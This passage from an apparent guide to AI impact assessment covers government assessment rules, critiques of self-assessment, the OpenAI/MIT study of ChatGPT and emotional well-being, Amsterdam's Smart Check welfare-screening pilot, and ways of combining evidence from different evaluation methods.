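### Official forms

Several governments require an assessment of this general kind. The main forms stood as follows in early December 2026:

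| | Who must do it | When | Published | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada:** Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments whose systems make or support administrative decisions | Before production, then on a schedule and after changes | The assessment; from level 2, also the peer review or a summary | Peer reviewers, from level 2 |
| **EU AI Act:** fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, if the system is high-risk | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Public bodies enter a summary in an EU database | National market surveillance authorities, which receive the results |
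| **EU AI Act:** post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | Throughout the system's life, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Nothing routinely | Market surveillance authorities |
| **EU Digital Services Act:** systemic-risk assessment and audit | Very large online platforms and search engines | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on the risks | Reports on the assessment and the audit, minus confidential parts | Independent auditors, every year, and the European Commission |
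| **US:** OMB Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact uses of AI | Before use; existing uses had until April 2026 | A list of AI uses and a summary of waivers, but not the assessments | A reviewer in the agency who did not develop the system; inspectors general |

None of these rules necessarily applies to a company that runs a health chatbot. Canada's and the US's rules bind only government bodies. The Digital Services Act applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Under the AI Act, the chatbot's status depends on whether it counts as a medical device or as a tool for emergency triage. A company outside all of these rules can still use their assessment forms.

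The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as essentially any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department that significantly modifies a system must complete an updated assessment. The assessment questionnaire's impact levels run from 1 to 4. According to the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer review begins at level 2, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production.

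The department that wants to use a system answers the questions that determine whether anyone else must review it. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials prioritise benefit claims give it a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which measures how well the department manages the risks. The final score is also 30, so the department earned no reduction for its safeguards. That still put the system at level 1, where the directive requires neither peer review nor notice to the people affected.

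Departments can't lower a system's impact level just by carrying out the required safeguards. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level changes only when a department completes a new assessment with updated information. The *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and that the Treasury Board's secretariat publish a yearly summary of compliance.

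The European Union's fundamental rights assessment covers the affected groups, the risks of harm to them, human oversight and the measures to take if something goes wrong. Organisations originally had to start these assessments in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses whose start date moved to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The recitals of the law's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

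The rules apply to a high-risk system introduced before the new start date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system for years without assessing its effect on fundamental rights. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

The EU's AI Office must also develop a questionnaire to simplify the fundamental rights assessment, and organisations may reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. Reuse saves work, but a team that starts from its privacy paperwork may identify mostly privacy risks.

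Under post-market monitoring, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) collects data on how the system performs in use. EU law therefore assigns the impact forecast and the data collection to different organisations. A hospital that uses another company's triage system has to write the assessment, while the company holds much of the evidence that could correct it. The hospital should ask for its contract to include regular access to the monitoring data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, only three months before the first duties begin.

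The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to public health, minors and well-being, including gender-based violence. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors. The audits check whether a platform has met its legal duties and don't measure how many people it has harmed. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI Act compliance for AI systems built into these platforms.

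In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued a memorandum on their use of AI in April 2025. Under the memorandum, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For each such use, the agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. The agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

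### What happens in practice

Researchers know little about which assessment forms work. A review that Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, cite found 38 different methods by 2021, and few template designers publish an evaluation. Bogucka and colleagues tried to improve on this in four stages:

1. They collected relevant passages from the EU AI Act, a US risk framework and an international standard, and organised them into a first draft with two compliance experts.
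2. They revised the draft four times in half-hour sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts.
3. They filled in the template for a real product, an app that monitors how employees behave in meetings in order to improve the meetings.
4. They showed the result to another eight practitioners and five compliance experts, along with a report in the usual format.

The 13 evaluators found that the new report was more complete than the usual one and covered a broader range of impacts. Its average ratings for completeness, breadth, and adaptability to different uses and roles ranged from 3.87 to 4.12 out of 5. The usual report also scored well on adaptability.

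This is reasonable evidence that professionals find the template useful, but the study did not test whether it helps them find harms. Many of the participants came from one technology company, and those in the design sessions had recruited one another. None took part as an employee whose behaviour the app would monitor. A better test would give two teams the same product and different templates, then compare the harms each team lists with the problems users later report.

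For many organisations, the choice of template doesn't matter yet. In September 2026 the watchdog for the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published a report on how the agency manages AI risks. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the IRS uses AI in hundreds of ways and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, adds that four of five cases had no documents on testing. Staff told the watchdog that they had checked the data but had not made recording the checks a priority. They may well have checked it, but without a record a new assessor can't tell what they checked or repeat the checks after an update.

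The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. It may struggle to fill in the evidence column for some of its systems. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that the same watchdog found the agency's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that staff cuts had left the agency short of people with AI skills and that its list of AI uses was incomplete. The agency is unlikely to assess systems missing from that list.

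Other agencies have similar problems. MeriTalk reports that the Department of Agriculture also missed the April deadline, and that its inspector general concluded it had put adopting AI ahead of security and governance. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose staff use AI chat tools in patient care, the inspector general found that leaders' wish to remove barriers to innovation had influenced oversight. According to FedScoop, the inspector general was concerned that leaders with this attitude were failing to recognise the tools' use as high-impact. Because inspectors general look for failures, we can't tell from their reports how common these problems are across the government, but the reports do show that a legal duty and a deadline are not enough to get the work done.

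### Criticisms and replies

**Assessors may measure what is easy to document.** Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights, distinguishes impacts from harms. In its example of a hiring algorithm, the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. Assessors have to define impacts in measurable terms, and those definitions may leave out much of what people experience. For example, an employer could equalise the error rates and still make applicants talk to a camera that cuts them off when they stammer.

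The study also points out that a system can cause harm while working exactly as specified. Accuracy tests can detect facial recognition errors that could lead to wrongful arrests, but they can't detect whether an accurate system frightens people away from a protest. Similarly, the clinic could cut nursing jobs even if the chatbot answered every question perfectly.

A fair argument for measurement is that regulators need something to check, and "people feel watched" is hard to verify. Data & Society doesn't reject measurement, but it recommends identifying the harms first, keeping the measured impacts as close to them as possible, and involving a broad range of people in designing the process. The team can draft its rows from interviews and complaints before looking for indicators. If it can't find an indicator for a row, it should keep the row and record the gap.

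Organisations assess themselves, and they have an obvious interest in low ratings. Even an honest organisation may not know what AI it is running. The US Department of Agriculture relied on yearly self-reports to track about 84 uses of AI. FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* quotes the department's inspector general as warning that this can create "a false sense of security".

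One solution is to bring in outside assessors. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of assurance from accounting, where reviewers examine both a company's records and how it produces them. The assessors work out who is responsible for what at each stage, interview everyone from managers to the people affected, score the system against a table of good practices, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

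The researchers ran both trials of their own method, so we don't know whether other assessors would find the same problems. They also did not test whether organisations that score well on process have less harmful systems. Outsiders may lack access to important data, and New York's experience with Local Law 144 shows that independent audits can also be unreliable. A sensible compromise is for the operator to describe the system and supply the data, and for an outsider to choose the samples and rate the rows.

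Many risk registers multiply estimated severity by estimated likelihood and sort by the result. This can misrank harms because the levels are ordinal, so they show which of two outcomes is worse or more likely but not by how much. In the forecast above, a missed heart attack has severity 5 and likelihood 2, so it scores 10. Suppose advice to use the wrong skin cream gives some users a rash that needs treatment, with severity 3 and likelihood 4. The rash scores 12 and ranks above the missed heart attack.

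If the team instead numbers the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order stays the same, but the heart attack scores 16 × 2 = 32 and the rash 4 × 4 = 16. The priorities have reversed, even though the team has learned nothing new about either problem. Adding up points, as Canada's questionnaire does, has the same weakness, because someone has to decide how many points each answer is worth.

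These scores are useful for a first pass through 200 rows, because a rough order is better than none. But the team should keep severity and likelihood in separate columns and review every row with severity 5, whatever its likelihood. It should also replace the levels with counts as soon as it has them, because "320 to 640 people a year" is much more informative than "20 out of 25".

Kim and colleagues find that most existing approaches to evaluating AI come without evidence that they work. When a system is already in use, though, assessors can check their forecasts fairly easily. Suppose they give a range for each of 20 forecasts and are 80% confident in each range. After a year, about 16 of the ranges should contain the measured value. If only eight do, the assessors are overconfident, and they should widen their ranges and rely less on their guesses about rows without data.

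Measures taken in response to a forecast complicate this check, because they can prevent the harm it predicted. If the team forecasts 500 delayed emergencies, the operator adds a nurse callback, and only 50 delays follow, the forecast may have been right and the callback effective, or the forecast may have been ten times too high. The team should therefore write down two forecasts beforehand, one with the planned measure and one without it. The team can check the first against the records, but checking the second requires a comparison group that doesn't get the callback.

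## Interpreting agreement and disagreement between methods

By now the chest-pain team has test results, counts from stored conversations, users' own accounts and perhaps a trial, and some of these will seem to contradict one another. **Triangulation** means studying one question with methods whose errors have different causes, then interpreting where the results agree and differ. It needs planning, because teams that run the methods separately often find that they have studied different questions.

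### Three ways to join methods

In a parallel design, the team studies one question with several methods and compares the results at the end. *Learning from AVA* (2026) evaluates an AI assistant for policy and development research this way, using a survey, causal estimates, usage logs and interviews. In the survey, only 24% of the people who used AVA had also used another AI service in the past week, compared with 80% of those still waiting for access. AVA's own logs could not have shown this difference. AVA may therefore have replaced ChatGPT or Gemini for many users, so the right comparison is with another AI service. The two groups aren't fully alike, though, because the 24% figure excludes people who got access but never used AVA.

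In a sequential design, researchers use each method to follow up on what the last one found. Interviews suggest that the chatbot backs down when users mention heartburn, stored conversations show how often it does so, and a trial tests whether a fix gets people to hospital sooner. *Extending the UXR Point of View Playbook* (2026) describes two such steps in research on the agent in Gemini Code Assist, a coding tool. In sessions with 32 participants, the researchers found that people wanted to work alongside the agent and correct it, whereas managers had imagined developers handing over a task and returning hours later. The researchers then surveyed 134 developers to measure how common such wishes were. The weakness of a sequential design is that later steps measure only what earlier ones found. A survey based on the 32 sessions will miss any concern that nobody raised in them, unless it includes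 open-ended questions.

A nested design puts one method inside another, such as a survey inside a trial. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of an AI tool, collected questionnaires and logs, and interviewed 14% of participants afterwards. Because the researchers know which version each interviewee used, they can compare the groups' accounts. In a trial about chest pain, the team should interview people after measuring the main outcome, since a long conversation about heart attacks could change what they do.

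Nesting can be as simple as asking participants one extra question. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) points out that a low usability score may come from a poor interface, unpredictable or invented answers, or a system that misread what the user wanted. Asking participants after each task what they had expected to happen helped the researchers interpret the scores.

### The joint table

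A joint table has one row per question and one column per method. Here is one for the health chatbot, again with invented figures:

| Question | Scripted tests | Stored conversations | Interviews and questionnaires | Trial of passing users to a nurse | Nurse-line records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the chatbot miss an emergency? | 1 in 1,000 scripted emergencies | 4 to 8 in 1,000 chest-pain conversations | 6 of 20 interviewees saw it back down | Not measured | Cannot show |
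| What do people do after such advice? | Cannot show | Rarely visible | 40% say they waited | Not measured | Cannot show |
| Does passing users to a nurse speed up care? | Cannot show | Cannot show | Most say they would prefer a nurse | 35 minutes sooner (interval 5 to 65) | Cannot show |
| Do people who never use the chatbot lose out? | Cannot show | Cannot show | Callers describe long waits | Not measured | 1 caller in 10 hangs up, up from 1 in 20 |

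The first row shows why each cell needs its denominator. The scripted tests count missed emergencies per emergency, while the stored conversations count them per conversation about chest pain. The listed rate for stored conversations is four to eight times the scripted rate, but if 5% of those conversations describe an emergency, the system missed 80 to 160 per 1,000 emergencies, roughly a hundred times the scripted rate. The gap probably arises because the scripted patients listed every symptom at once, which also made the forecast in the team's impact assessment wrong.

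It helps to distinguish "not measured" from "cannot show", because more money can fill only the first kind of gap. The second row relies entirely on people's own reports of what they did, so it is the weakest evidence in any argument that uses it.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than a single result only if the methods don't always make the same mistakes. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot is safe enough. Each of its two methods passes a safe chatbot 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. One pass raises the probability that the chatbot is safe to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the methods err independently, two passes raise it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04), or 95%. If they always err together, the probability stays at 82% after the second pass.

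A model grader and a simulated user built on the same model could easily make the same mistake. For example, the model might treat jaw pain as a dental problem. When playing a heart-attack patient whose only symptom is jaw pain, it would describe a toothache and accept advice to see a dentist. When grading the conversation, it would pass that advice. After 5,000 such conversations, the team would have a satisfied simulated patient and a passing grade for each one, all because of one mistake. If the chatbot also runs on that model, its answers would contain the same mistake.

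Using models from different companies for the simulated user and the grader, as ImpactBench did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Clinicians' labels on a random sample are a better safeguard.

Methods that involve people can share errors as well. A thumbs-up button and a voluntary survey both attract users with strong feelings, so their results may agree and still misrepresent everyone else. Before looking at results, the team should write down how each method is most likely to be wrong, and in which direction. Agreement is weak evidence if both methods tend to overrate the chatbot, but much stronger if one tends to overrate it and the other to underrate it.

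### ChatGPT and emotional well-being

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied whether ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being. They analysed records of ordinary use, surveyed users and ran a trial. They were especially interested in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud.

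| Part | Data | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation analysis | About 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations | Heavy users' conversations showed more emotional cues on every classifier |
| Survey | 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users | Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but few in either group did |
| Follow-up | Some 6,000 heavy users over three months | Most showed few cues, and a small group showed them in over half of their conversations |
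| Trial | 981 people over 28 days | People who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes |

A heavy user was someone who, on at least one day, ranked among the 1,000 people sending the most Advanced Voice messages. The researchers compared heavy users with a random sample of Advanced Voice users. To protect privacy, a language model applied 25 classifiers to the conversations, and no person read them. Five classifiers covered broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. If one of these detected its theme, the model applied related, narrower classifiers, which checked, for example, whether the user expressed affection or ChatGPT used a pet name.

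The follow-up of heavy users also tracked how the share of conversations with emotional cues changed over time among those active on at least 14 days. For most of them the share stayed flat or fell, but for a minority it rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT played a part in the increase because they didn't know what else was going on in those people's lives.

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine combinations of format and task. The format was text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant one. The task was a daily personal topic, a daily practical topic, or no set topic. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, so dropout may have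 made the groups less alike.

At the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. They all used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

The reported effects of voice have changed since the first publication. In March 2025, Phang and colleagues reported that people assigned to a voice did better on several measures than people assigned to text, after adjusting for how long they had used ChatGPT. This adjustment can bias the comparison, because the assigned format may affect how long people use ChatGPT. If an engaging voice draws lonely people into long sessions, voice and text users with equal usage may differ in how lonely they were to begin with. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial, and its revised version reports no significant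 effects of the assigned formats or tasks. People who chose to use ChatGPT more still had worse outcomes.

That last finding is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't assign the extra use. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Heavy use could lead people to socialise less, result from socialising less, or both.

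#### Where the parts agreed

All the parts suggest that emotional use is concentrated in a small group and that heavy users show more of it. How much their agreement strengthens the evidence depends on which parts we compare.

The conversation analysis and the trial used the same classifiers, so they could share an error. In the trial, a classifier flagged a conversation if it flagged any message in it. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 39% of fifty-message ones, even when none contains an emotional cue. People with longer conversations would then look more emotional. Phang and colleagues ran a further analysis to adjust for length, and the classifiers labelled each conversation as a whole in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. But a classifier that mislabels jokes as affection would do so in both datasets.

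The questionnaires provide a more independent check because the answers don't pass through a classifier, and self-reports and classifiers can both be wrong but usually for different reasons. In the trial, the heaviest users reported more emotional dependence. The researchers could also link survey answers to conversations for about 400 users outside the trial, and those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

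#### What only the trial could test

In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers found emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. Only the trial could test whether voice itself makes people more emotional, because it assigned participants to voice or text. It found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional cues, and ChatGPT itself showed them more often in text than in either voice. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

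The trial could also distinguish the chatbot's behaviour from the user's. The chatbot showed more emotional cues with the engaging voice than with the distant one, but users of the engaging voice did not clearly show more themselves.

Another trial included the non-chatbot comparison group that this one lacked. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The researchers found no significant differences in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. This doesn't settle whether ChatGPT affects loneliness or social health, because a companion chatbot is a different product and the trial may have missed a modest effect.

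The OpenAI and MIT study has other limits. It analysed only conversations in English. Its survey was a voluntary pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used only the app, even though Advanced Voice was at first available only on phones. OpenAI's staff co-wrote both papers, and the company controlled the usage data. The researchers registered the trial's main questions in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable results on those questions, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis of private conversations. The data date from late 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's versions of ChatGPT.

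### An ordered check for disagreement

When two methods disagree, it is better to check whether both results could be right before looking for faults in the less welcome one, as teams are often tempted to do. The difference between ordinary ChatGPT use and the trial is a good example.

1. **Did both methods examine the same version of the system?** The trial's voices had special instructions about personality, so they differed from the voice the public used.
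2. **Did they cover the same people?** Ordinary users had chosen to talk aloud. Nearly 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before.
3. **Did they measure the same construct?** Emotional language is not the same as loneliness. On this point the comparison is fair, because both parts counted emotional cues with the same classifiers.
4. **Did they cover the same time span?** Participants had 28 days to get used to an assigned voice, and a habit may take longer to form.
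5. **Did they look at the same link in the chain?** In the medical-advice trial, the models named relevant conditions while their users often didn't, and both results were correct.
6. **Is one of the methods wrong?** Possible causes include a grader's errors, people who didn't answer, dropout and chance.

Self-selection is still a plausible explanation for the difference after this check, but the unusual voices and inexperienced users could also have contributed. A trial would help separate these explanations if it took people who already use voice, moved a random half to text, and gave the rest the standard voice.

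The fifth question is easy to overlook when the results use similar words. Schwartz and Waters cite a field study of generative AI at work in which employees handled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of work and found their days more intense and fragmented. A manager who had seen only the models' capability scores might have expected a simple gain in productivity. The scores and the field study can both be accurate, because a model may do each task well while the working day as a whole gets harder.

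### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, shows how hard it can be to explain a disagreement afterwards. Caseworkers in the city screen applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias.

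Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the wider story, which Lighthouse reported with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. It didn't use nationality or gender, but other characteristics can correlate with them.

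#### Bias tests before use

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city looked at the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Other measures were available, and they didn't all point the same way. These are Lighthouse's figures for the original model:

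| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. This is possible because investigators considered a larger share of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, about 60% compared with 47% for Dutch applications in these figures. When such rates differ, narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on another.

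The city then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less, to reduce the bias against people with non-Western nationalities. It also tested its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which is a sensible step that many evaluators skip. Here is which group was wrongly flagged more often at each stage:

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
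| Original model, before use | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before use | About equal | The city made no attempt to correct this |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

#### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. (The sources give different dates for the pilot, all between April and August.) According to Lighthouse, bias reappeared in the opposite direction, investigations increased, and an investigation was about as likely to be justified as when caseworkers did the screening.

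openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the final evaluation found the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about the same comparison, because more investigations with an unchanged success rate would mean more people wrongly investigated. They may use different baselines. Lighthouse's account is easier to check, since it published its data and code, but the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of the earlier results when it reran them.

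The sources also differ on whether people screened the same applications as the model. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center story says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, may explain the discrepancy. It says an employee checked the applications the model had flagged, and staff handling the others could still refer them for investigation. This is a poor substitute for screening the same applications independently, because someone checking a flag already knows the model's result.

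#### Working through the disagreement

The ordered check shows that the original model's bias against non-Dutch applicants and the pilot's bias against Dutch ones come from different versions of the model. That leaves the question of why the reweighted model treated the two nationality groups about equally on old applications but unequally on new ones.

The **population** had changed, since the model was tested on applications from 2021 and 2022 but used on people who applied in 2023. Its training data were even less typical. Over half of those cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. As with the model grader that looked for missed emergencies, a larger share of flags are wrong when true cases are rare. If a model flags 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of the others, 27% of its flags would be wrong when half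 of all applications deserve investigation, and 83% would be wrong when only 7% do. Lighthouse thinks the city set the threshold for flagging too low, which could explain the extra investigations but doesn't readily explain which groups fared worse.

The **construct** may also have shifted. The city admitted that the label "worth investigating" depended on subjective judgment. Experts may have applied it differently in the pilot, where their decisions affected real applicants, than in the earlier checks, which had no consequences.

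The time span was short, which makes chance harder to rule out, and the relative difference alone is not enough to judge the result. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about one percentage point lower for women to five points higher. If the rates were 33% and 27%, also a 22% relative difference, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

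A better pilot could have settled much of this. The city could have had caseworkers screen a random half of the applications without seeing the model's scores, and let the model screen the rest. Investigators who didn't know where a referral came from could then have judged the referrals from both halves, along with a sample of the applications that weren't flagged. The team would then have compared the model and the caseworkers over the same months, on similar applicants, and by the same standard for a justified investigation.

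#### The recipients' council and the city's decision

Long before the pilot, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, had advised the city to stop the project. City staff presented the project to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, the council objected that the model used characteristics such as year of birth, that processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the problem, and that the city's use of algorithms lacked democratic control. The council said about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

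The city removed age and some other characteristics but carried on. Its bias tests measured whether the model spread wrongful investigations evenly. They couldn't answer the council's main objection, which was about whether the city should be scoring applicants for suspicion at all. Under the ordered check, the tests and the council were addressing different questions, so a good test result was no reason to dismiss the council's advice.

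The city had also completed assessments of the model's effects on data protection and human rights. The city's register lists the model as out of use but still includes claims that it treats groups more equally and identifies cases better than staff do. Those claims date from before the pilot, but a reader could easily mistake them for the pilot's results.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. Council members backed the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It had once expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year.

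If Lighthouse is right about performance, stopping was reasonable because the model offered no clear benefit to justify the risk. The bias result alone is a weaker argument for stopping, because Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in the city's own test. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

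## Combining results from different methods in numbers

A team can multiply results that measure successive steps in a process, and average results that measure the same quantity. Results that measure different parts of one broad construct, such as reliability, are harder to combine, and people disagree about whether to combine them at all. No formula could have combined Amsterdam's bias tests with the council's objection, because they addressed different questions.

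### Multiplying along the chain

Suppose people use the health chatbot 1,000,000 times a year. It gives wrong advice in 2% of uses, people act on 40% of the wrong advice, and 5% of those who act come to harm. (The figures are invented.) The yearly number of harms is

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 400

The first rate could come from stored conversations, the second from a user study and the third from hospital records. Medical researchers do something similar with "chains of evidence", which join studies of how a treatment affects a warning sign to studies of how well the sign predicts the illness (Villner and Bottai, 2025, *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*).

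Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, add severity to the calculation:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure and the level of automation) × average severity of harm

The middle factor depends on how easily a person can catch a failure before it does damage. An operator can therefore reduce harm by adding an approval step or an off switch, even if the model's accuracy doesn't improve.

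The formula assumes that harm occurs only after a failure, so it would miss the longer waits on the nurse line. It also assumes that the failure rate is the same at every level of automation, although Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that highly automated systems may meet more unusual cases.

Their main example shows how easily such a formula can produce a number that means little. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah set the maximum possible loss at $500 million and the chance that a failure causes a loss at 0.9, then work backwards to a failure probability of 0.98. But $440 million is the loss from one bad release, not the average loss across all the firm's releases, most of which presumably went fine. Similarly, a team can't work out how often its chatbot fails from one death linked to it.

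### Ranges instead of single figures

The three rates for the chatbot are uncertain. Suppose the plausible ranges are 1–3% for wrong advice, 30–50% for users acting on it and 2–10% for harm. The three lowest values together give 60 harms a year, and the three highest give 1,500.

That range is too wide, because all three rates would have to be at the same end at once. In a simulation, a computer draws one value at random from each range, multiplies the three, and repeats this many thousands of times. If all values within a range are equally likely, the middle 95% of the results runs from about 130 to 1,060. Only one time in 1,000 do all three draws fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges. (The average result is 480 instead of 400, because 5% is below the middle of the range from 2% to 10%.)

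The simulation treats the errors in the three estimates as unrelated, which may be wrong. If the people who agreed to a follow-up were unusually anxious, they may have been more likely both to act on the advice and to report harm. Both rates would then be too high, and the simulation would understate the uncertainty.

The team can also use the ranges to decide what to measure next. Establishing that the harm rate was exactly 5% would narrow the estimate to between 150 and 750, while establishing that exactly 40% of people act on wrong advice would narrow it only to between 80 and 1,200. The team should therefore spend its money on following people who acted, since knowing the harm rate narrows the estimate more.

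### When users catch the worst errors

The product can be badly wrong even if all three rates are correct. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 wrong answers are serious errors and the rest are minor. Users notice most of the serious ones, perhaps because the advice sounds absurd:

| | Wrong answers | Chance of harm if acted on | Acted on | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 2,000 | 32% | 200 | 64 |
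| Minor | 18,000 | 2% | 7,800 | 156 |
| **Total** | **20,000** | **5% on average** | **8,000** | **220** |

People still act on 40% of the wrong answers, and the average wrong answer would still harm 5% of those who followed it, but there are 220 harms rather than the 400 calculated from these averages. If the serious errors were instead the most convincing, and people acted on 1,600 of them and 6,400 of the minor ones, there would be 640 harms.

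The harm rate among people who acted on a wrong answer, 2.75% in the table, gives the right total. It is a mistake to use a rate for all wrong answers instead, such as clinicians' estimates of what would happen if people followed them. If the team can't track the people who acted, it can sort the errors by severity and multiply separately for each group.

It is hard to tell from conversation records which errors users catch. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines eight kinds of "invisible" failure, such as "the confidence trap" and "the walkaway", which researchers identified by reading transcripts from the public WildChat collection. They then had two language models look for these failures in 10,000 transcripts. Such labels could help a team choose which users to contact, but the team would still have to ask those users what they noticed.

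### Measurement trees

Multiplication doesn't work for a construct such as reliability, whose parts don't form a chain. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, propose a **measurement tree** for such constructs. The data are at the bottom, and each node above summarises the nodes beneath it by a stated rule. Readers can work down from the score at the top to see what produced it.

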